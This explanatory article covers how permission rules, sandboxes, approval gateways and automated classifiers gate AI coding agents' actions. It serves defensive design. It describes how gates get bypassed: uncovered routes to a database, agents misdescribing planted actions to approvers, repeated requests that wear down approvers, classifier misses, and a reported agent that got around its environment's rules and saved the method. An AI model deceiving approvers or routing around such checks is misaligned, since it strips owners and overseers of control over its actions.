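Fifty years ago, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended listing the permitted actions and refusing all others, under the name *fail-safe defaults*. If somebody leaves a permitted action off the list, the system refuses it, the user complains, and somebody fixes the list. A system that lists forbidden actions instead will allow any that somebody forgot to include, and probably nobody will notice.

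The sandbox doesn't have to interpret commands, because the operating system enforces the limits while a command runs. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project's folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It has no direct connection to the network, and a person or an automated process must approve each new internet address it needs. These limits also apply to any program the command starts.

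However, the sandbox covers only shell commands. The University of Vermont warns its Claude Code users that the built-in file tools and the shell reach the same files, and that a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other. The two sets of controls described by Anthropic overlap as follows:

| What acts | Permission rules | Sandbox, when switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in tools for files and web pages | Covered | Not covered |
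| Shell commands | Covered, by the text of the command | Covered |
| Programs that a shell command starts | Not checked one by one | Covered |
| Tools from separate local programs | Covered when the agent calls the tool | Not covered |
| Helper programs that Claude Code runs automatically | Not covered | Not covered |

The user has to run Claude Code itself in a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own limits) to put everything in the table behind one boundary. The built-in sandbox is off by default and doesn't work on Windows without a Linux layer.

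Even when the sandbox is on, commands can read most of the files on the computer, including those that hold passwords and keys, unless the user blocks access to them. Anthropic provides no built-in list of such files, so the user has to name each one or block whole folders.

Turning on the sandbox can also remove prompts. In its usual mode, Claude Code runs sandboxed commands without asking, generally even when a rule requires approval for every shell command. Rules about particular commands still trigger a prompt. Huang and Zhou write that Codex can likewise run without interruptions because its sandbox limits the damage.

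This exchange is sensible when the possible harm is to files that the sandbox protects, but less so when the harm is on another company's server. The sandbox limits which addresses a command may contact, but by default it doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Once the user has allowed a database provider's address, the sandbox can't distinguish a request to back up the database from one to delete it.

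Many database programs can't connect from inside the sandbox. For these, Anthropic suggests letting one script run outside it, with a rule to require the user's approval each time. The script then has the user's full access, and the agent may be able to edit it, so the user needs to read it before approving each run.

### Routes to a database

A designer can look for uncovered routes by drawing a graph. One point stands for the agent and another for the protected effect, such as the loss of a database. The points between them are the tools, programs, keys and services the agent could use, and an arrow from one point to another means the first gives access to the second. A route is any path along the arrows from the agent to the effect.

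The gates form a *cut* if every route from the agent to the effect passes through at least one of them. To test this, the designer removes every gated point from the drawing. If a route remains, the action can go ahead without approval.

Take a woman who runs an online shop and keeps her customer records in a database at a hosting company. She uses a coding agent to maintain the shop's website, and she wants nobody to delete the database unless she approves it on her phone. There are three obvious ways to delete it:

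- *Web console.* The hosting company's website has a delete button, and pressing it sends a request to her phone.
- *Command line.* The company supplies a program that can delete the database with a typed command. Her coding agent has a rule that sends a request to her phone before it runs this command.
- *Programming interface.* Other programs can ask the company's service to delete the database if they supply a key. A key is stored in the website's settings, and no approval is required.

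The programming interface has no approval step, and the rule for the command line may not apply when a script runs the command. She might still conclude that the database was safe if she tried only the button and the typed command, because both would produce an approval request.

She could add a rule for each script she knows about, but her agent can write new ones, so the list would never be complete. Requiring approval for every command would cover the scripts too, but she would get far more requests and would have to spot any deletions in them herself.

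In the graph, the button, the typed command and the programming interface all send their requests to the same service at the hosting company, which would be a better place for the gate. If that service holds each deletion until she approves it, one gate covers all three routes, as well as any script the agent writes later. Karl Menger's 1927 theorem gives the general rule that the smallest number of gates needed to cover every route equals the largest number of routes that share no possible gate position. Here that number is one, as long as the company lets her put a gate on its service.

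She now has to check that she has described the right effect. She fears losing the records, and an agent can erase them without deleting the database. The website uses an ordinary database login to save orders. If that login can also empty the tables, the agent could use it to erase every record without sending a request to the deletion service.

The simplest fix is to remove that power from the agent's login, because a route the agent can't use doesn't need an approval prompt. This follows the principle Saltzer and Schroeder call *least privilege*, that each program should have only the access its job requires.

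The agent might also be able to turn off the approval requirement and then delete the database normally. The setting therefore needs at least as much protection as the database. The table counts the routes at each stage:

| Route to losing the records | Separate checks | One check at the service | Plus a limited login and protected settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web console | Asks | Asks | Asks |
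| Command line, typed directly | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Command line, run by a script | Goes ahead | Asks | Asks |
| Programming interface with the stored key | Goes ahead | Asks | Asks |
| Emptying the tables with the website's login | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Refused |
| Turning off the approval requirement first | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Asks |
| **Routes without approval** | **4** | **2** | **0** |

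The count of zero applies only to the routes in the table. She would also have to consider the backups, the hosting account as a whole, and any automatic process that installs the agent's changes on the website. An agent that can't delete records itself might still write a faulty update that deletes them when the website runs it.

### Who can change the gate

Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the problem of settings with an auditor who wants to know whether a user called O'Hara could read file X. The auditor first checks whether O'Hara has access, then whether he can change the list of people who have access, then whether he can change who may edit that list, and so on.

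For the shop, the auditor would ask who can turn off the approval requirement, replace the phone that receives the requests, or make someone an administrator. Apple had to trace a similar chain of permissions when it restricted adding fingerprints and changing passcodes on stolen phones. The shop owner can prevent her agent from making these changes by giving it a separate account with no administrative rights and no access to the administrator's password and recovery codes.

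Coding agents need the same protection for their own settings. Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from changing the files that hold its permission settings, even in folders where they can write to other files. Anthropic explains that a command could otherwise grant itself permissions or install a helper that runs outside the sandbox. The user can't exempt individual files from this block, only turn off all of the sandbox's file restrictions.

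Thareja and colleagues similarly let an agent edit the user's project files without approval, but require it to ask before writing anywhere else in her home folder. They made this rule because an agent that changed its own configuration might also change its permissions.

Auditors should check extensions too. Claude Code accepts *mods*, add-ons that run their own code inside the program. According to Anthropic, a mod on a personal installation without an organisation's controls can approve an action that one of the user's rules forbids. An organisation can set rules that individual developers can't override, and on installations with those controls, a mod can't override a refusal by default.

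### Routes that nobody listed

Attack tests can reveal a route missing from the list, but they can't show that the list is complete. Anderson made this point about the "tiger teams" that tried to break into computers in his day. A team's failure to get in didn't show that the system was secure, because the result depended on who was in the team.

An agent may also find a route that its designers missed. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a reported incident in which an agent got around the rules of its task environment despite being told not to, and saved the method for later use.

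The shop owner can check the hosting company's records for routes that bypass the approval prompt. If the database keeps a log of deletions, she can compare it with the approvals on her phone. A deletion with no matching approval must have come through an uncovered route or a fault in the gate. This check won't restore deleted data, so she should try it first on a copy of the database, with the agent doing ordinary work and every approval refused. The agent must not have access to the log.

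A more radical solution is to remove most of the routes. Anderson thought that even the insecure computers of 1972 could support a safe database service if users could only submit queries and couldn't write programs. Every request would then go through the query system, which could check it. The people who built and maintained the system would still have to be trustworthy.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI agents. Before an agent starts, it must declare what it needs, such as certain documents and one address to send a report to. The system then gives it access only to what it declared. A gateway holds all the passwords and keys and is the agent's only connection to the outside world. The declaration can also name actions that need a person's confirmation, such as sending an email or transferring funds.

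A gateway like this would make a cut easy to find, but agents would be much less useful if they could do only what someone had foreseen. The gateway also wouldn't prevent every harm. Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent could leak confidential information through a series of steps that are each permitted, such as reading internal data, summarising it and writing a report. Every step passes through a gate, but each gate checks only that step and not the whole sequence.

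Claude Code already has an optional setting that keeps some keys away from sandboxed commands. The command gets a placeholder, and software outside the sandbox substitutes the real key when the command contacts an approved address. The agent then can't copy the key from that command and use it elsewhere. But its requests to the approved address still work, so the shop owner would still need a check before deletions.

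### When a check fails or gives no answer

A gate that covers every route still needs a rule for when a check fails or gives no answer. Zabolotnii proposes that an action should go ahead only if every required check returns a clear pass, so a single fail or unknown result blocks it regardless of the others.

The alternative is to add the results into a score, which can let a serious problem through. Suppose three checks look for different problems and have weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The system blocks an action when the weights of the problems found add up to 0.6 or more. No single problem can then block an action, because the largest weight is only 0.45. For each problem to be able to block an action on its own, the threshold must be no higher than the smallest weight, 0.25. The system then blocks the same actions as it would under a rule that every check must pass.

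Zabolotnii took these weights and the 0.6 threshold from a software vendor's published example and tested them on 174 constructed code changes. Half were faulty, with faults that included writing outside the permitted folder and disabling tests. The score let through 80 of the 87 faulty changes. Requiring every check to pass let through seven at first and none after Zabolotnii improved the checks. This rule also blocked two of the 87 legitimate changes.

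The results were much worse on 124 new cases written by an AI model that hadn't seen the checks. The strict rule and the best version of the score each let through 35 of 79 faulty changes. Even excluding faults the checks weren't meant to catch, the strict rule missed 16 of 62. Blocking changes that fail a check doesn't help if no check covers the problem, just as a strict gate at the web console doesn't protect the programming interface.

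If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing, commands run without it by default, although the permission rules still apply. Users can turn on the `failIfUnavailable` setting to make Claude Code refuse to start instead. Anthropic suggests this for organisations that require the sandbox, but warns that Claude Code will then not start on ordinary Windows machines.

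When an action has to pass every check, the combined false alarm rate is nearly the sum of the individual rates, as with a phone that demands both a fingerprint and a passcode. Ten independent checks that each wrongly block 1% of legitimate actions would together block about 9.6% of them, and only about 13% of jobs with twenty such actions would finish without an interruption.

Blocking an action can cause harm beyond lost time. Zabolotnii lists delayed medical care, denied services and downtime among the possible harms, but the study didn't measure how often they would occur in practice. Its false alarms occurred in constructed cases, so they are weak evidence about a real workplace.

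Blocking an action doesn't have to end the job. In one of Zabolotnii's examples, an agent is preparing a medication order from an out-of-date list. The system holds the order and has the agent fetch the current list, and then a qualified clinician reviews it. For the shop, holding a deletion for a day would usually do little harm, while a mistaken deletion could be permanent, so blocking is the better default. When an agent restarts a failed website, any delay keeps customers out, so the owner might reasonably let it go ahead if a minor check returns no result.

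## Does a genuine approval cover the action that is carried out?

When the shop owner touches the sensor on her phone to approve a deletion, the hosting company learns that she agreed to something. Her approval covers what happens next only if the phone showed her the true action and the company carries out that action and no other. The second condition requires *effect binding*, which makes an approval valid for only one exact action.

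### Amount and payee

Banks in the European Union already have to meet both conditions for most online payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the rules for strong customer authentication, which requires at least two of something the payer knows (such as a PIN), something she has (such as a phone), and something she is (such as a fingerprint). The check produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once.

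For online payments, the rules also require *dynamic linking*. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. Any change to either makes the code invalid. The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen against tampering throughout the process.

Suppose a woman approves an €80 payment to her plumber. If software on her laptop changes the amount to €800 or replaces the plumber's account with another, her code no longer works.

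The rules also let a payer approve a batch of payments at once, such as a small firm's wages. The code then has to be specific to the total and to the list of payees. It doesn't have to be specific to the amount each payee gets, so a bank that did only what the text requires could leave those amounts open to change after approval.

Some payments don't need a code. A bank may skip the check for a payee on the customer's trusted list, for later payments in a series with the same amount and payee, and for payments of up to €30 until they total €100 or there have been five in a row. These exemptions are standing permissions, and the law requires the full check when a customer adds someone to the trusted list or sets up a series.

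The EU is revising the directive behind these rules. The Council of the EU adopted the new package by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The measures in the new regulation will take effect gradually, between 18 and 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*.

### Signing something the phone doesn't show

Engineers call the first condition "what you see is what you sign". It fails when whoever controls the screen benefits from showing text that doesn't match the data being signed. An agent that writes its own approval prompts has the same control over the text the approver sees.

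Passkeys don't solve the problem by themselves. A passkey is a cryptographic key that a phone or computer stores and uses in place of a password. To check it, a website sends a fresh piece of data, called a *challenge*, and the device signs the challenge together with the website's address. A bank could put a summary of a payment into the challenge so that the signature covers the payment. But the device doesn't display the challenge. The customer sees whatever the web page shows her, so the signature doesn't prove that she read the payment summary, only that her key signed it.

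Android's Protected Confirmation does sign what it displays. As the Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* explains, the signing key is in the same isolated part of the processor that draws the prompt. A payment goes like this:

1. The bank's app supplies a short sentence, such as "Ashlyn, send $500 to Jordan?", and a one-time number from the bank.
2. The isolated part of the processor draws the sentence on the screen.
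3. If the user confirms, the key signs the sentence and the number.
4. The bank checks the signature, makes sure that it hasn't seen the number before, and compares the sentence with the payment it is about to make.

The comparison in step 4 is easy to forget. Google's *Android Protected Confirmation* warns banks that the sentence is the only part the user has confirmed. If the bank took the amount from the other signed data instead, it could send a sum the user never saw.

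Google's *ConfirmationPrompt*, a reference page for programmers, describes the assurance as very high and says it should hold even if an attacker has taken over the core of Android. According to the same page, the prompt may be unavailable while accessibility services are running. Agents often operate phones through these services, so an owner might be unable to get the prompt on the phone her agent was using. The action would then have to wait, or the bank would have to offer another way to approve it.

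In April 2023, Google's *Secure mobile payment transactions enabled by Android Protected Confirmation* (2023) announced a planned pilot in which customers of the Swiss bank UBS would use the feature to confirm payments on Pixel 6 and 7 phones. According to Ciudad's *Google baraja retirar una proteccion de Android para las transacciones* (2024), by December 2023 Google was moving to drop the feature, and hardly any phones apart from Google's own had adopted it.

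The Android Open Source Project's *Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation* explains that the feature was expensive to maintain because each phone maker had to write its own screen-drawing code for the isolated part of the processor, with no shared version to copy. App developers preferred keys that require a fingerprint or passcode, which Google's engineers described as less secure but more widespread.

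Google may never have finished withdrawing the feature. *Revert "Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation"*, a change in the records of OmniROM, an independent version of Android, undid the decision as an "inadvertent partial deprecation". Google's *Android Security Paper 2024* (2024) still lists the feature, and the reference page, which Google last updated in February 2026, has no notice of its withdrawal. A bank can't count on its customers' phones having the feature.

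### How one email gets approved

An amount and a payee describe a payment fairly completely, but an email has a subject, a body, attachments and perhaps several recipients. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway called Agent Step-Up (ASU) that extends dynamic linking to any action an agent takes through a tool. ASU runs on a separate computer from the agent and holds the credentials for actions such as sending mail and moving money, so the agent has to go through it.

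Suppose a woman asks her agent to email a weekly report to her boss.

1. *The request.* The agent sends the gateway a call to the email tool, with the recipient, the subject and the text. It can add an explanation in its own words.
2. *The canonical description.* The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, so that the same action always produces the same description. It puts addresses in lower case, for example, and writes out file paths in full. The description names the tool, the kind of effect ("send"), every recipient and every other detail of the call, along with the user, the session and an expiry time. It leaves out the agent's explanation. If the call contains a field that the email tool doesn't define, the gateway refuses it.
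3. *The digest.* The gateway computes a digest of the description, a string of fixed length that changes completely if a single letter of the email changes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two descriptions with the same digest.
4. *The policy.* The gateway's rules allow the call, refuse it or require approval. If the agent has never written to this address before, they require approval. The gateway stores the description and gives the agent nothing but a reference number.
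5. *The card.* The woman opens an approval page on her phone, which comes straight from the gateway. The gateway has drawn the card from the stored description: SEND to "boss@example.test", then the subject and the text. The agent's explanation sits in a closed box with a label warning that it may be false.
6. *The signature.* If she agrees, her phone verifies her and signs with a passkey.
7. *The execution.* The agent repeats its request with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and sends the email it stored in step 4. If the agent supplies different details this time, nothing goes out.

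The mathematics is short. Let d be the description and H the function that computes a digest. The gateway works out h = H(d), and the phone signs the challenge

c = H(h, i, n, g)

where i is the reference number, n is a random number that the gateway uses only once, and g is the digest of any standing permission the woman grants at the same time. Her signature therefore fits one email in one request. The gateway could have relied on comparing digests alone, but sending its own stored copy is safer, because the agent's second message then has no influence on what goes out.

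The card needs as much care as the signature. The gateway puts every recipient in the title, makes invisible characters visible, marks text it has shortened, and keeps names the agent chose separate from the gateway's own labels. It also never produces the same card for two different actions, because the woman could then read the whole card and still not know which action she was approving.

If she ticks "allow similar", the gateway creates a standing permission based on the email she has just approved. The permission may let the text vary, up to a set length, but never the recipient, and it limits how many times and for how long it can be used. This is much narrower than a rule that allows a whole family of commands.

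### Where the binding stops

An approval can cover only what the description contains. If an agent asks to run a script and the description gives just the file's name, somebody could edit the file after the approval, and the approved call would then run the edited version. A designer can prevent this by adding a digest of the file's contents to the description. Tempo's fingerprint check on code reviews similarly includes the exact version of the change in its prompt.

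Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols, to prove that the gateway carries out only what the person approved, and at most once per approval. The first part of the proof rests on three assumptions:

- The person decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only she can register the first passkey in her name. The gateway enforces this with a one-time token that reaches her by a route outside the agent's reach.
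- The approval page shows the card that belongs to the challenge.

The researchers then dropped the assumptions one at a time, and each time Tamarin found a way for an unapproved action to go through. The third assumption is needed because passkeys don't display what they sign. Android's Protected Confirmation could have removed that need, at least for actions that can be described in a short sentence.

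The passkey may also reintroduce the passcode fallback, because the gateway requires the phone to verify its user and the passkey standard lets the phone do this with either a passcode or a fingerprint. This wouldn't help an agent with no access to the phone, but it could help a partner or a thief.

Some products already bind an approval to a specific action. In the researchers' tests, Google's Agent Payments Protocol and an approval design from Microsoft both refused to carry out anything other than what the user had approved. Results were more mixed for the software packages that developers use to build agents. Of the eight packages where the researchers could measure binding, three passed fully, including OpenAI's, which rejects a paused run if the details of the call have changed by the time the run resumes. In four others, the action could still change after the approval. None of the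 ten packages in the audit appeared to produce a signed record that an outsider could check.

### Testing the card against false descriptions

To find out how much each part of the gateway contributes, Kodathala and colleagues built nine versions of the approval step, most of which lacked some part of the full design. In one version the approval applied to the agent's whole run rather than to a particular call. In another, the card showed the agent's own description. They then tested these in three ways:

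- *Scripted trials.* A hostile agent tried 28 scenarios against the different versions, for a total of 27,108 trials.
- *AgentDojo.* This is a public benchmark in which an agent working on a user's task meets planted instructions to do something else. The researchers replayed 609 pairs of a user's task and a planted one.
- *Language models as approvers.* Fifteen models from nine companies judged 23 false requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them.

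No people took part. In the first two tests, a short program acted as the approver. One program compared everything on the card with the user's task, another missed differences at rates the researchers had set, and a third treated whatever the agent wrote as true.

Binding the approval to the call gave the clearest result. Changing or repeating the action after approval worked every time without binding and never worked against the full gateway. This is expected from the design, since the gateway runs only its stored copy.

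Binding doesn't protect a person who approves the wrong action. In the AgentDojo test, the agent described the user's task while requesting the planted one. This attack succeeded in 54% of cases when the approver saw the agent's description, and in 3% when it saw the gateway's card. In that 3%, the planted actions were all ones that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

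The 3% is a best case because it comes from the program that compares the whole card with the task and misses nothing, which the researchers call better than any person. For the program that treated the agent's words as true, false requests still succeeded 54% of the time when the card included the explanation. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. The closed box in step 5 is therefore a risk for a trusting owner, and leaving it out seems the safer default unless she needs the agent's reasons to decide.

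Another version showed only the payee and the amount, as dynamic linking requires. When the approver sometimes overlooked differences and the agent described its actions honestly, 20% of planted actions got through, compared with 6% with the full card. The gateway bound every detail in both versions, but an approver can't object to a line of an email that isn't on the screen, even if the signature covers it.

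### Language models as approvers

The fifteen language models caught 30% of the false requests when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. The lowest score any model got with the card was 90%, well above the highest score with the description, 52%. In one version of the email to the boss, the real call included a recipient the user hadn't asked for. All fifteen models approved this call when they read the description and refused it when they read the card.

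The agent's explanation did little to worsen these models' decisions. Removing it from the card changed at most two of each model's 34 decisions, so the models behaved more like the program that reads the card than the one that relies on the agent.

The card also made the models refuse 16% of the harmless requests, though they had refused none from the description. Most of these refusals occurred because the researchers had used stand-in text, such as "<report placeholder>", for the body of an email, and the card showed it. The placeholder was a fair reason to object, and the models cited it in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the refusal rate would have been about 2%.

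Even the 2% figure may not carry over to daily use, because the test used only eleven harmless requests, which the researchers wrote to closely resemble the false ones. In a test with simulated approvers, all 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks finished without a wrongful refusal and needed about three approvals for every four tasks.

### Does the phone add anything?

One version of the gateway showed the same trusted card on the agent's own computer, with no phone and no signature. It performed as well as the full design in every AgentDojo comparison and in 137 of the 140 scripted ones. The other three differed because the full design offered "allow similar" and this version didn't.

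Breckenridge and colleagues proved that an approval needs a trusted device outside the agent's control. Their proof is consistent with the experiments because the two assume different degrees of compromise. In the proof, the agent has complete control of the computer, including the screen, whereas in the experiments it could lie about its actions but could never alter the card. A card on the laptop was therefore bound to do as well as one on a phone, as Kodathala and colleagues themselves point out.

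| What the agent controls | Trusted card on the same computer | Trusted card on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Its requests and its explanations | Works | Works |
| The whole computer, including the screen | Fails, because the agent can change the card or answer it | Works, if the owner registered the phone safely |
| The computer and the phone | Fails | Fails |

The experiments covered only the first row, and the proof concerns the second, so the negative result is not evidence that a phone is useless. It does suggest that moving a prompt to a phone won't help much if the agent still writes the text, since most of the successes against the weaker versions came from text written by the agent. A team with limited time should fix the card and the binding first.

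Whether to add the phone depends on how likely the agent is to gain control of the computer, which neither work estimates. For an agent inside a well-tested sandbox, a prompt that the sandbox can't touch may be enough. A coding agent that runs commands freely under its owner's account has far more chances to interfere with the screen, so the phone looks worth the trouble there. Kodathala and colleagues also favor a phone because its signature lets an outsider check later that the owner's key approved the action. A hospital or a bank might want that record even if it trusted its computers. The phone's advantage disappears if the owner keeps the same passkey on the computer where the agent runs.

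### Asking again

The gateway was weak against repeated requests. Without limits on requests, an agent that kept asking always eventually got approval from the simulated approver that overlooked some differences. The gateway's limits allow one open card per session and at most six calls a minute, and lock the agent out after three refusals. With these limits on, repeated requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

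The earlier formula for a gate with three alternative paths gives a similar figure. If an approver wrongly accepts each of three requests with probability p, it becomes

1 − (1 − p)³

For an approver who misses one false request in five, this comes to 49%. The limit on refusals keeps the figure from approaching 100%, but can't bring it below p. To keep the total under 10% with three chances, the approver must catch more than 96.5% of false requests. On average, the language models reached that level using the card, though some fell short. Nobody has run the same test with people.

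## What happens when people approve by habit or hand approval to software?

The program that simulated a careless approver in the gateway experiments missed the same share of false requests however many it had already seen. People probably miss a larger share as they see more requests. Someone who gets dozens of prompts a day, nearly all of them harmless, may start approving them without reading, which security researchers call *approval fatigue*. The gate still holds each action until the person answers, so it appears to work even though they are approving requests without judging them.

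The problem is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2010 to 2013 which found that few people paid attention to permission screens when installing apps, that people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when they resembled familiar ones, and that the effect of a browser warning depended heavily on its design. Login prompts have the same weakness. In 2022, Uber reported that an intruder had kept triggering login requests on a contractor's phone until the contractor accepted one.

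### What a 93% approval rate shows

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively.

They may well do so, but the rate alone can't show it, because most requests may deserve approval. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, m the share of harmful requests that a user approves, and f the share of harmless ones that she refuses. Her approval rate is then:

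hm + (1 − h)(1 − f)

Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and two users each approve 930:

| | Careful user | User who approves by habit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Harmless requests refused | 50 of 980 | 69 of 980 |
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |

The two users differ in m, which is 0% for the careful user and 95% for the other. Harmful requests are so rare that a user who went from catching all of them to catching none would raise her approval rate by only two percentage points.

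Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. The gap suggests that users read plans more closely, but it doesn't measure attention either, because they can reject a harmless plan when they would rather do the job another way.

### How many harmful requests people catch

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so they are an imperfect measure of how carefully people read.

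People are poor judges of their own attention, though. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a hidden fault. They fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. More frequent users of agents did no better. The participants were checking finished work rather than approving actions, but the same overconfidence could affect answers to a survey about prompts.

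A more direct method is to plant harmful requests and count how many people approve them, much as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends planting known errors in an agent's output. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these two rates come from different people and don't show how any one person changed over time.

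Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt with a short description approved 55% of the harmful requests. The volunteers may have been careless because none of their own files were at stake, but people also do better when judging requests is their whole task.

Volunteers approved fewer harmful requests when the prompt gave them more information. One version showed the exact action, the user's original instruction, the relevant history, and a sentence combining them, for example that the attachment the agent wanted to send contained data copied from raw invoices. Volunteers who saw this version approved 24% of harmful requests, but they took about twice as long (33 seconds instead of 16) and refused 14% of harmless requests, up from 8%. Most of the improvement came from the added information, since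 volunteers who saw the same facts as a plain log approved 33% of harmful requests. With only 20 people per version, the difference between 24% and 33% could be chance.

### From approving to not being asked

A user who is tired of prompts can stop most of them. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. Many allowed any Python program, for example, and an agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

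Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. A sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had given standing permission for a command that starts another copy of the agent without restrictions.

Experienced users let Claude Code run without approvals more often than new users do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users did so in about 20% of sessions. Among people with at least 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%, according to jc-aiwiki, an online summary of the study. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them have probably stopped approving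 each step and instead watch and intervene when needed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's own text reposted by The Greek Courier, adds that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the rise may come from people changing the settings to suit preferences they already had.

Agents can mishandle files when users switch off approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for instance by showing the name of a script but not what it would do to the user's files.

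A user could set standing rules carefully by deciding, before the agent starts, what it may never do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. Some participants approved or denied each action individually. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

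People who set rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who decided every case. The rules themselves caused little of this difference. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They felt just as much in control as those who decided every case. Yan's experiment doesn't show why they approved so many, but it does show that "ask" protects people less than it seems to. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two of the seven unrequested actions and none of the requested ones, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it.

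### How an automated approver decides

Software companies have responded to approval fatigue by letting another AI model answer the prompts. Claude Code's version is called *auto mode*, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook (2026)*, it is now the built-in starting mode on every plan. Anthropic describes how it treats each action:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow any code.
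2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead too, because the user can review and undo them later.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block the action. It first gives a quick yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick check flags the action, the model looks at the same material again, reasons about it, and makes the final decision.

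The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't bias its decision. It judges whether the user authorised each action. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't clearly authorise the agent to delete colleagues' work from a shared server.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

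Codex's reviewer agent has a narrower job, because most actions run inside the sandbox without any review. Trębacz and colleagues give a sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer denied seven. Codex found another way to do four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had 720 prompts.

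Both designs let some actions through without review. Auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that the reviewer evaluates only requests to cross a boundary. If a standing permission already lets commands leave the sandbox, neither the reviewer nor the user checks them.

### Software compared with a tired person

The reviewer in Codex approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests, a higher rate than the 93% that Anthropic attributes to fatigue. Here too, the useful figures are the share of harmful actions that went ahead and the share of harmless ones that didn't:

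| Who decided | On what | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One clearly dangerous command each | 86% | Not reported |
| Auto mode | The same commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, earlier version | 52 real actions that went too far, and 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
| Codex's reviewer (Trębacz and colleagues) | Invented cases of going too far, and real requests that users had approved | 10% | At most 0.9% |
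| Volunteers with an ordinary prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 12 requests each, half of them harmful | 55% | 8% |
| Volunteers with the fullest prompt | The same | 24% | 14% |

Only the first two rows compare people and software on the same commands, and the software did far better. Anthropic ran this study on its own product, but ordinary differences in set-up can't easily explain such a large gap.

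The 17% miss rate better reflects everyday risk, because those actions came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample had only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

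Some of these misses result from reducing interruptions. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of the real harmful actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. An action goes ahead if either the quick check or the slower one passes it, so adding the slower check cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The same tradeoff applies to a phone that accepts either a fingerprint or a passcode.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks, the share the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which auto mode missed 81% of harmful actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of the missed actions were file edits that never reached the classifier, so a better classifier wouldn't have stopped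 them. It isn't known how people would have done on the same scenarios.

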